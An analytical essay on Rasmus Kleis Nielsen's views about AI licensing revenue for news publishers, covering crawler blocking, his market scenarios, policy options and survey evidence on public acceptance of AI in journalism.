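AI companies that don't send publishers readers could still pay them through licensing deals, which let the companies use publishers' content to train models or help answer questions. In December 2024, Nielsen responded in Nieman Lab to a claim by the news site Axios that AI was proving lucrative for publishers. He predicted that in 2025 most publishers would earn nothing meaningful from licensing, and that the exceptions would mostly be large companies whose revenue would rise by a few percent at most.

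Nielsen's main example was Dotdash Meredith, an American publisher. Such disclosures are rare, but its parent company's accounts showed that OpenAI was paying it around $16 million a year. That was about 1% of the more than $1.5 billion in revenue Dotdash Meredith was on course for in 2024. Nearly all of the payment is profit, since the company was already producing the content. But Nielsen expected the decline of print to affect its revenue far more in 2025. He made the same point about the German publisher Axel Springer, whose OpenAI deal was reportedly worth about $10 million a year, well under 1% of its media revenue.

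In a Reuters Institute survey about a year earlier, 35% of news executives thought most of the licensing money would go to big media companies, and 48% thought there would be very little for anyone. Nielsen said both groups had been right so far. He hoped publishers would find this liberating, because they could stop waiting for technology companies and concentrate on making something the public values.

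### What publishers have earned since

AI companies have signed many more deals since then. Meta struck seven multi-year deals in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc., and has since added Condé Nast (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). In November 2026 Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Later that month, Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reported that Apple had offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations so that Siri can use their journalism. Some of these organisations are local, which is unusual. The financial terms are secret.

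The biggest deals have also grown. According to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024. News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, reportedly got far more, at least $250 million over five years. It has since signed a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. Together, the two deals could bring in about $100 million a year.

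Nielsen's own example, Dotdash Meredith, is now the most interesting test of his prediction. The publisher, since renamed People Inc., made $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up 49% in a year. That was 13% of its $409.9 million in revenue, but the category includes more than AI. Davies notes that Apple News, Apple's news app, was a significant contributor alongside Meta, and the company's licensing also covers short videos for Netflix and branded products. AI's share must therefore be below 13%, and outsiders can't tell whether it is more than a few percent. The whole category grew by about $17 million over the year while print revenue fell by $25 million, so Nielsen's comparison with print still holds, though by a much smaller margin.

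For most publishers, his prediction was right for 2025 and still looks right a year later. In his July 2026 post, he cited Cloudflare's estimate of about 50 agreements. Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company that is trying to build a licensing market. Because WAN-IFRA, a global publishers' association, alone represents more than 3,000 news companies, he concluded that fewer than 2% of major and medium-sized publishers had a deal.

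He acknowledged that this percentage depends on what counts as a deal. ProRata, a small AI company that builds search tools for publishers' own sites, has agreements with more than 200 partners that own almost 1,500 publications. It promises to share half the advertising revenue from its answers with the publishers whose content it used. If these agreements count, 2% is far too low, but they are very different from an annual payment from OpenAI. Publishers have become slightly more hopeful, but in the Reuters Institute's latest survey only 20% expected substantial revenue from AI licensing, while 49% expected a minor contribution and 20% expected nothing.

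Other publishers have gone to court. Press Gazette counts around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023 and around six against Perplexity. Many companies both sue and sign deals. News Corp, for example, licenses its content to OpenAI and is suing Perplexity. CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 after failing to agree on terms, and Perplexity replied, "You can't copyright facts." This is a real problem for news publishers because the facts in a story are often what a reader wants from a chatbot. A group of American, British and Canadian publishers won the first round of a case against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Nielsen expects it to take years to establish what the law allows, and a small publisher can't afford to test it in court.

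### Who will supply AI answers about current events?

In his July post, Nielsen argues that promoters have the best reasons to supply the documents AI systems draw on, which is a problem for readers as well as publishers. These systems often rely on grounding, which means basing an answer on documents retrieved when someone asks the question. A model's training doesn't include this morning's news, so its answers about current events can only be as good as the documents retrieved.

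A PR firm's clients pay to get a message in front of people, so they get what they paid for if a chatbot repeats it, even if nobody visits their websites. Promoters are therefore investing in "answer engine optimization," which means writing pages that match the questions people are likely to ask and structuring them so that AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can easily read them. They have plenty of staff for this work. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States has 6.4 PR professionals for every reporter.

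No client pays a newspaper to spread its stories, so if a chatbot repeats one without sending visitors or money, the newspaper has paid for reporting that benefits someone else. Many publishers respond by blocking AI crawlers. Nielsen cites figures from Buzzstream, a marketing software company, according to which 79% of top news sites block crawlers that gather training data, and 71% also block those that retrieve pages to answer questions.

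Nielsen doesn't claim that publishers' content is always better. Public bodies such as NASA and the World Bank also make large amounts of material available to AI companies, which he thinks is arguably good for users. He also accepts that current events may be a small part of what people use AI for. He worries that promoters can carry on indefinitely on these terms, while publishers may not be able to.

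The argument about incentives is convincing, but Nielsen gives no data on how often AI answers about the news draw on PR material. The blocking rates are weaker evidence than they appear because publishers usually block crawlers through a file called robots.txt, which is only a request. Zhao and Berman cite research showing that some AI crawlers rarely check it.

Google is an even bigger complication because American publishers can't keep their content out of AI Overviews without also leaving its search results. Neil Vogel, People Inc.'s chief executive, told investors that he would like to block the AI products alone, but "if we were to turn off AI, we would turn off search". The UK's competition regulator has told Google to separate the two, and Google is testing a way to do so. For now, Google still uses publishers' work in its answers. AI Overviews showed Ziff Davis's content 2.7 billion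 times, ten times as often as people clicked through to it. In Google's case, then, promoters aren't replacing publishers yet, but publishers may eventually be unable to afford the reporting.

Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose readers. Zhao and Berman compared news sites that blocked the crawlers, mostly from mid-2023, with sites that had not yet done so or never did. In the six weeks after blocking, traffic fell by about 7% relative to the comparison sites. Three separate sources of traffic data, one based on browsing by real households, gave similar estimates, but only one estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero. The effect appeared among the 50 largest publishers but not among those ranked 101 to 500. After about 20 weeks it was no longer statistically significant.

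Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is possible, but 7% is a surprisingly large effect when chatbots sent publishers very few readers at the time, and the main sample includes only 24 sites that blocked. They also ended this part of the analysis in May 2024 to avoid the effects of AI Overviews, so the results may not apply to blocking today. At most, the study suggests that a large publisher that blocks loses a modest share of its visits, perhaps temporarily. It can't show whether blocking helps publishers win better deals, which is the main reason to accept that loss. An AI company can easily replace one publisher that blocks alone, but would find it much harder to replace all of them.

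### Nielsen's four scenarios

Nielsen sorts the possible outcomes by how many publishers get deals and how much those deals are worth. He says the resulting scenarios can overlap.

| Scenario | Deals | Value | What AI answers about current events would draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Few | Low | Mostly promoters and content farms, plus a few publishers with deals |
| Mass licensing | Many | Low | More news, but possibly of poor quality |
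| Anchor customers | Few | High | News agencies and a few large publishers |
| Something for everybody | Many | High | Potentially a wide range of news, but he considers this very uncertain |

Nielsen thinks the market is heading towards the status quo scenario. It has a "market for lemons" problem, in which buyers who can't easily judge quality pay a low price for everything, so producers of good material leave. Content farms can survive on those prices because their material costs almost nothing to make.

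Mass licensing would resemble programmatic advertising, the automated sale of ad space that brings many publishers a little money. Several companies are building systems for this. Microsoft's marketplace pays publishers each time it uses their content, an "a la carte" model that Vogel contrasted with OpenAI's lump sum in Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025). The RSL Collective, run by Leeds's nonprofit, wants to offer AI companies the work of all its members for a single price. When the Reuters Institute reported on it this year, it had about 1,500 media members, but its licence was not yet active. Mass licensing may help publishers get more news into AI answers, but the lemons problem will remain if rates stay low.

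News agencies are the obvious candidates for the few large deals in the anchor customers scenario. They already sell in bulk to other businesses, and their output is almost all news. AFP and the Associated Press each publish more than 300,000 text stories a year and Reuters more than 2 million, compared with perhaps 50,000 items at a big newspaper, many of them recipes or opinion pieces. Agencies are also used to depending on a few big customers: the London Stock Exchange Group pays Reuters News $325 million a year, around half of its revenue. These deals could give AI answers reliable news to draw on in major markets, but most other publishers would be worse off, because readers could get that news from a chatbot and the money would go to the agencies.

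Recent deals point to different scenarios. Anthropic's agreement with the Associated Press fits the anchor customers scenario, and News Corp's income is starting to fit it too. Apple's offer to local publishers could lead to mass licensing, depending on what it pays. Some of the money is for content other than news. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. A licensing market can grow quickly through product reviews and celebrity coverage without much improving AI answers about a war or a budget.

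### Why good deals for many would take politics

Nielsen doubts that the market will produce many high-value deals with publishers, because AI companies don't seem to want them. Some reportedly offer individual engineers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and he argues that they would spend as freely on exclusive access to news if they thought it would give them an edge over rivals. They also don't seem to believe that the law requires them to pay. If neither competition nor the law gives them a reason to sign deals, governments would have to provide one.

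He lists several ways to do this. Legislators could help publishers bargain collectively, or require final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. They could also tax AI companies and earmark the money for news, or create a statutory licence that lets AI companies use publishers' content if they pay a set rate. Almost all of these need new laws, and passing them is slow and uncertain. Governments would also risk a conflict with the United States, which tends to regard foreign technology regulation as protectionism. In 2024 he had also argued that publishers who say they hold politicians to account should think hard before relying on them for favours.

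Experience with social media gives publishers another reason for caution. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. The Tow Center points out that AI companies can't plausibly say, as Meta did, that they don't need news. They argue instead that they don't have to ask permission or pay for it. A government could therefore have more leverage over them if its courts or legislature reject that argument.

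Publishers are also trying to gain leverage without new laws. The BBC, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* are among the founders of SPUR, a coalition that sets shared standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. More than 40 new members joined in October 2026, including *The New York Times*, AFP and *The Economist* (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). But SPUR doesn't negotiate for its members, who can still make their own deals.

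Denmark shows how far publishers can get by bargaining together without a law to back them. Almost the entire Danish news industry negotiates through one organisation, DPCMO. It has interim agreements with Google and other search engines over the excerpts they show, but OpenAI refused to take part in mediation, and DPCMO sued it in February 2026. No Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI when the Reuters Institute reported on the dispute. OpenAI can apparently do without a small country's news, even if its publishers refuse to sell as a group.

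Another political option doesn't depend on AI companies. A Danish commission on media subsidies, whose work Nielsen took part in, proposed direct public support for independent publishers, based on how much they invest in editorial work and with safeguards for their independence. This would help pay for reporting whatever technology people use to read it, but it would not by itself give publishers a reason to let AI crawlers in.

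## Will the public accept AI in news?

Most publishers can't expect much money from AI companies, so they still depend on people who value their work. Nielsen has surveyed the public about AI since 2024, when he and Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Felix Simon joined them for the later editions. The newest, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), added Australia, Finland and Norway. For this edition, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country in August and September 2026. YouGov set quotas for age, education, political leaning and other traits, but the samples are not random, so the researchers disregard differences of two percentage points or less.

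### What people do with AI, and what they expect from newsrooms

In the six original countries, 51% of respondents now use a generative AI system every week, up from 18% in 2024, and 28% use one every day. The most common purpose is getting information. In the 2026 survey, 38% had used AI for this in the previous week, up from 11% two years earlier. Only 9% had used it to get news, though that share has tripled since 2024. Many people also encounter AI without looking for it. 57% had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine, and 49% had seen an AI feature on a news site or app.

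People are much less willing to let AI make the news. Across the nine countries, 67% are comfortable with news made by humans, 19% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. These attitudes have barely changed since 2024. Simon reports in *Should journalists use AI for writing?* that 43% of Americans are comfortable with the most realistic arrangement, in which a journalist makes most of the news with some help from AI.

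Respondents also expect AI to make news cheaper to produce but less transparent and less trustworthy, which Nielsen summed up as good for the owners and not so good for him as a reader. Some respondents to the 2025 *Digital News Report* expected AI to make news more up to date and easier to understand. But the suspicion that AI will benefit owners more than readers has some basis because, as Simon argues, newsrooms are tempted to use the time AI saves to produce more stories.

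These expectations look worse beside what people expect of other sectors. In the 2025 survey, large shares assumed that news organisations use AI often or always, behind only search engines and social media companies. The largest group of respondents thought AI would make their own experience of news worse. Respondents assumed that scientists used AI much less, and had high hopes for what it would do in science. People also don't seem to object to AI in all media. In the 2024 edition, according to the Reuters Institute, pessimists about AI in news outnumbered optimists by 8 percentage points, while optimists about AI in entertainment led by 17.

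Nielsen suspects that people overestimate how much AI the news industry uses. He may be right, but "often" is vague, and a newsroom that uses AI every day for transcription and translation arguably uses it often.

### Why people are sceptical

Nielsen (2026) argues that news organisations draw a lot of attention to their mistakes with AI and very little to what works. He offered this explanation in his closing talk at the Nordic AI in Media Summit in Copenhagen in May 2026, transcribed as *What's in it for me (as a member of the public)?* The *Chicago Sun-Times*, for example, published an AI-generated list of recommended books, some of which did not exist. *The New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader's views as a remark he had made.

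Nielsen admires organisations that admit such errors, and he joked that *The Guardian* would report them anyway. But he said technology companies relentlessly promote what AI will do for their users and leave others to find the faults. Journalists have an old saying that they don't cover the planes that land, and he thinks they treat their own use of AI the same way.

He acknowledged going beyond the survey data here, and the newest edition suggests a broader cause. People are also pessimistic about how governments and politicians will use AI, though neither group is known for admitting its AI errors. Simon and colleagues found that perceived dishonesty drives the pessimism, which would mean that people distrust AI in news partly because they already distrust the news.

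That distrust is much older than generative AI. Nielsen and Fletcher studied surveys from 115 countries over almost half a century and found that average trust in news has fallen since the 1980s, and that the decline sped up as digital technologies became mainstream. Even in the 1980s, fewer than half of people said they trusted the news. The United States is an extreme case, with trust dropping from around 70% in the 1970s to a little over 30%. If general distrust explains most of the scepticism about AI, publicising successful AI projects won't remove much of that scepticism.

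### Four ways to respond

In the talk, Nielsen sorted newsrooms by whether they are using more AI or limiting it, and by whether they tell the public about their choice.

| | Less AI | More AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent about it** | Resigned journalism | Furtive AI journalism |
| **Explicit about it** | Romantic journalism | Modernist journalism |

A resigned newsroom carries on roughly as newspapers have since the 19th century and hopes for the best. Nielsen doubts that anyone would call themselves resigned, but he thinks the label fits some organisations. A furtive newsroom builds AI into more and more of its work and says little about it beyond a small grey note on a summary and a policy page that takes several clicks to find.

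Nielsen's example of romantic journalism is the manifesto that Zetland's Lea Korsgaard launched with a counterpart at Mill Media, a British local news company. Romantics aren't against technology, but they want to keep AI mostly in the background and say so loudly, partly to distinguish themselves from other publishers. Modernists believe that journalism can be better than it has ever been and that technology will help. Nielsen guessed that most of his audience leaned modernist, but he thought modernists had been much worse than romantics at explaining their reasons to the public.

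He has since written a book chapter, "Four different responses to public skepticism around AI in news", for a collection edited by Agnes Stenbom Swedling, one of the summit's organisers. In it, he says that no single response is right, and that the wider question is whom publishers are doing this for and whether they can explain its value to those people.

The surveys suggest that staying silent about AI is a poor choice for a newsroom, however much AI it uses. People assume that newsrooms use AI, so a resigned newsroom gets little credit for its restraint and a furtive one isn't hiding much. Romantic journalism comes closest to what people say they want. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), respondents preferred news led by humans and favoured AI for background work such as editing and translation.

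In practice, publishers mix these approaches. *Politiken*, a Danish newspaper, has used AI to write code for interactive features, including a "death machine" that uses the lifestyle details readers enter to predict when they will die. It also promotes the human side of its journalism through video podcasts and live debates.

Modernists have a particular problem, because disclosing the use of AI can reduce readers' trust. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon ran a US experiment with real AI-generated articles. Readers trusted news less when it was labeled as AI-generated, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Listing an article's sources removed most of this loss of trust.

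Yet people say they want to be told when journalists use AI. In a survey by Trusting News, an organisation that helps journalists earn trust, 94% of respondents said journalists should disclose it. About half of Americans call such disclosure very important, according to *As newsrooms look to innovate with AI, Americans remain skeptical and distrusting*, a report from the University of Minnesota's Hubbard School. A publisher may therefore lose some of people's trust by making the disclosures they ask for. This gives modernists a reason to explain what readers gain as well as which tools they used.

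### The public test

Nielsen ended the talk by proposing a "public test" for AI in news, which a use of AI passes if members of the public can see how it benefits them. Professionals already judge each other's tools, and a speaker at the summit had proposed a "hot-dog stand test", which checks whether an AI system can handle the peculiarities of a country's language and culture. Nielsen wants to keep such standards but have the public judge as well.

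The proposal draws on earlier research led by Benjamin Toff as part of the Reuters Institute's Trust in News Project. Toff and his colleagues asked journalists and members of the public in several countries what makes people trust news. Journalists talked a lot about transparency, but members of the public rarely brought it up. Members of the public cared more about whether they knew the brand and whether its news helped them in everyday life. They also wanted fairness. For many of them, this had less to do with left and right than with "us and them", meaning whether a news outlet respects people like them and reflects their community. Nielsen remarked that someone like him can easily say that news outlets do, because journalists have long made news for and about people like him.

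People can favour disclosure when a pollster asks about it, as nearly everyone does in the surveys, and still not think of it when asked why they trust a newspaper. Trusting News also came to believe that transparency alone was not enough, and began helping journalists teach the public about AI. More than 80% of people in its research said they would welcome such teaching.

But teaching people about AI may not make them more accepting of it. Simon and colleagues found that, among people who have heard of the same number of AI systems, those who know more about AI use it and trust it slightly less because they know its limitations. The Hubbard School similarly found that the Americans who know most about how news works have the least confidence in newsrooms' use of AI.

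Nielsen's test has no scoring system and is easier to apply to some uses of AI than others. The Swedish tabloids *Aftonbladet* and *Expressen* built chatbots for the football World Cup, and a fan can quickly decide whether they are any good. Software that writes routine stories more cheaply will probably fail the test unless the publisher spends the savings on something readers notice. The test is hardest to apply to tools that readers never see. If a reporter uses AI to search thousands of leaked documents, readers benefit from the story but have no reason to credit AI. A publisher that took the test too literally might neglect that kind of work and build more chatbots.

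The public can also be wrong. People might accept a convenient summary that contains errors, at least until someone notices them, which is a good reason to keep the professional standards as well.

### Do people act on their doubts?

Nielsen's warning that public distrust of AI won't protect publishers has mostly held up since 2024. Weekly use of AI has nearly tripled in two years, while comfort with AI-made news has hardly moved. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that people who use AI for information say they now use news less, and search engines less still, though such self-reports can be unreliable. There is also some evidence that publishers keep a role, since CJR describes interviews in which people treated chatbots as a supplement to reporting, not a substitute for it.

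But his idea of AI pragmatism, that people use AI despite distrusting it, needs some revision, because many users do trust it. Of those who used AI for news, 72% trusted the answers. The 2026 *Digital News Report* has a lower figure, 44% of the people who get news from chatbots, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. People who trust AI may be more likely to start using it, or using it may lead people to trust it, and the surveys can't show which.

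Simon also warns against reading too much into the comfort gap. People may not notice when a journalist has used AI, and they may have very different things in mind when a survey mentions it. He expects them to become more accepting over time. In the Hubbard School's survey, the heaviest users of AI were also the most confident in newsrooms that use it, which fits his expectation. But so far, people haven't become more comfortable with AI-made news as AI use has spread, which suggests that using AI doesn't make them much more comfortable with it.

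This may be because people judge the two by who benefits. Someone who asks a chatbot a question gets a quick answer. When a newspaper uses AI, the same person may expect the owner to save money and the news to get worse. If so, familiarity with AI won't be enough to win people over, and Nielsen is right that publishers have to show readers a benefit.

### Will trust become more valuable?

As part of his hypothesis about connections with people, Nielsen expects trust to matter more as a way for publishers to stand out. He said this differed from a "provocation" Simon offered on an earlier panel. Simon has since written that trust does not, at this stage, seem central to why people rely on AI. Asked why they use it, 64% of users chose faster and easier answers, and 56% chose interacting with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

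These figures are evidence against Nielsen's view if he means that trust will keep people from switching to chatbots. They are much weaker evidence about how people choose between publishers. People could take most everyday questions to AI because it is convenient, but still go directly to the publishers they trust. That would fit the split market that Shuwei Fang expects. According to the Reuters Institute, she predicted at the summit that trust and brand identity would define the market's premium end, where publishers might offer member communities and live events.

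There is little evidence about what people do. Simon and colleagues found that 18% of respondents have paid access to AI, the same share as for news, so people will pay for a tool they value mainly for convenience. In the Hubbard School's survey, nearly half of Americans had no interest in getting news from chatbots, but 40% said they might if news organisations committed to verifying the answers. That is encouraging for Nielsen's hypothesis, but it is another measure of what people say they would do. A better test would be to offer people a slower, verified news chatbot from a publisher they trust alongside a faster general one, and see which they keep using.
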